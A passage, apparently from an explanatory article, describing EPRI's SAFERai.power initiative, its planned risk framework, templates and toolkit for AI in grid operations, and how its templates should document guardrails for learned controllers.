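Utilities don't yet have a common format for such evidence. SAFERai.power, which EPRI launched in 2026, is meant to provide one for AI in grid operations. T&D World lists three planned outputs:

- a risk framework with failure modes, levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use
- templates in which suppliers and utilities document a system's risks
- an open-source toolkit for assessments that become more demanding with the risk

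The 28 founding members include NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, Con Edison, Microsoft and Nvidia. Having both suppliers and utilities fill in templates is sensible, because the supplier knows how it trained the policy and the utility knows its own grid. But companies that sell or use AI are helping to write the criteria for judging it.

At the launch, all three outputs were still plans. For learned controllers, much will depend on how the templates treat assumptions. If a form only records whether a system has guardrails, the entries for Malik's one-step veto and the village's recovery shield would be the same. A better form would record which disturbances the guardrail covers, what happens when no safe action exists, and who has checked the fallback.
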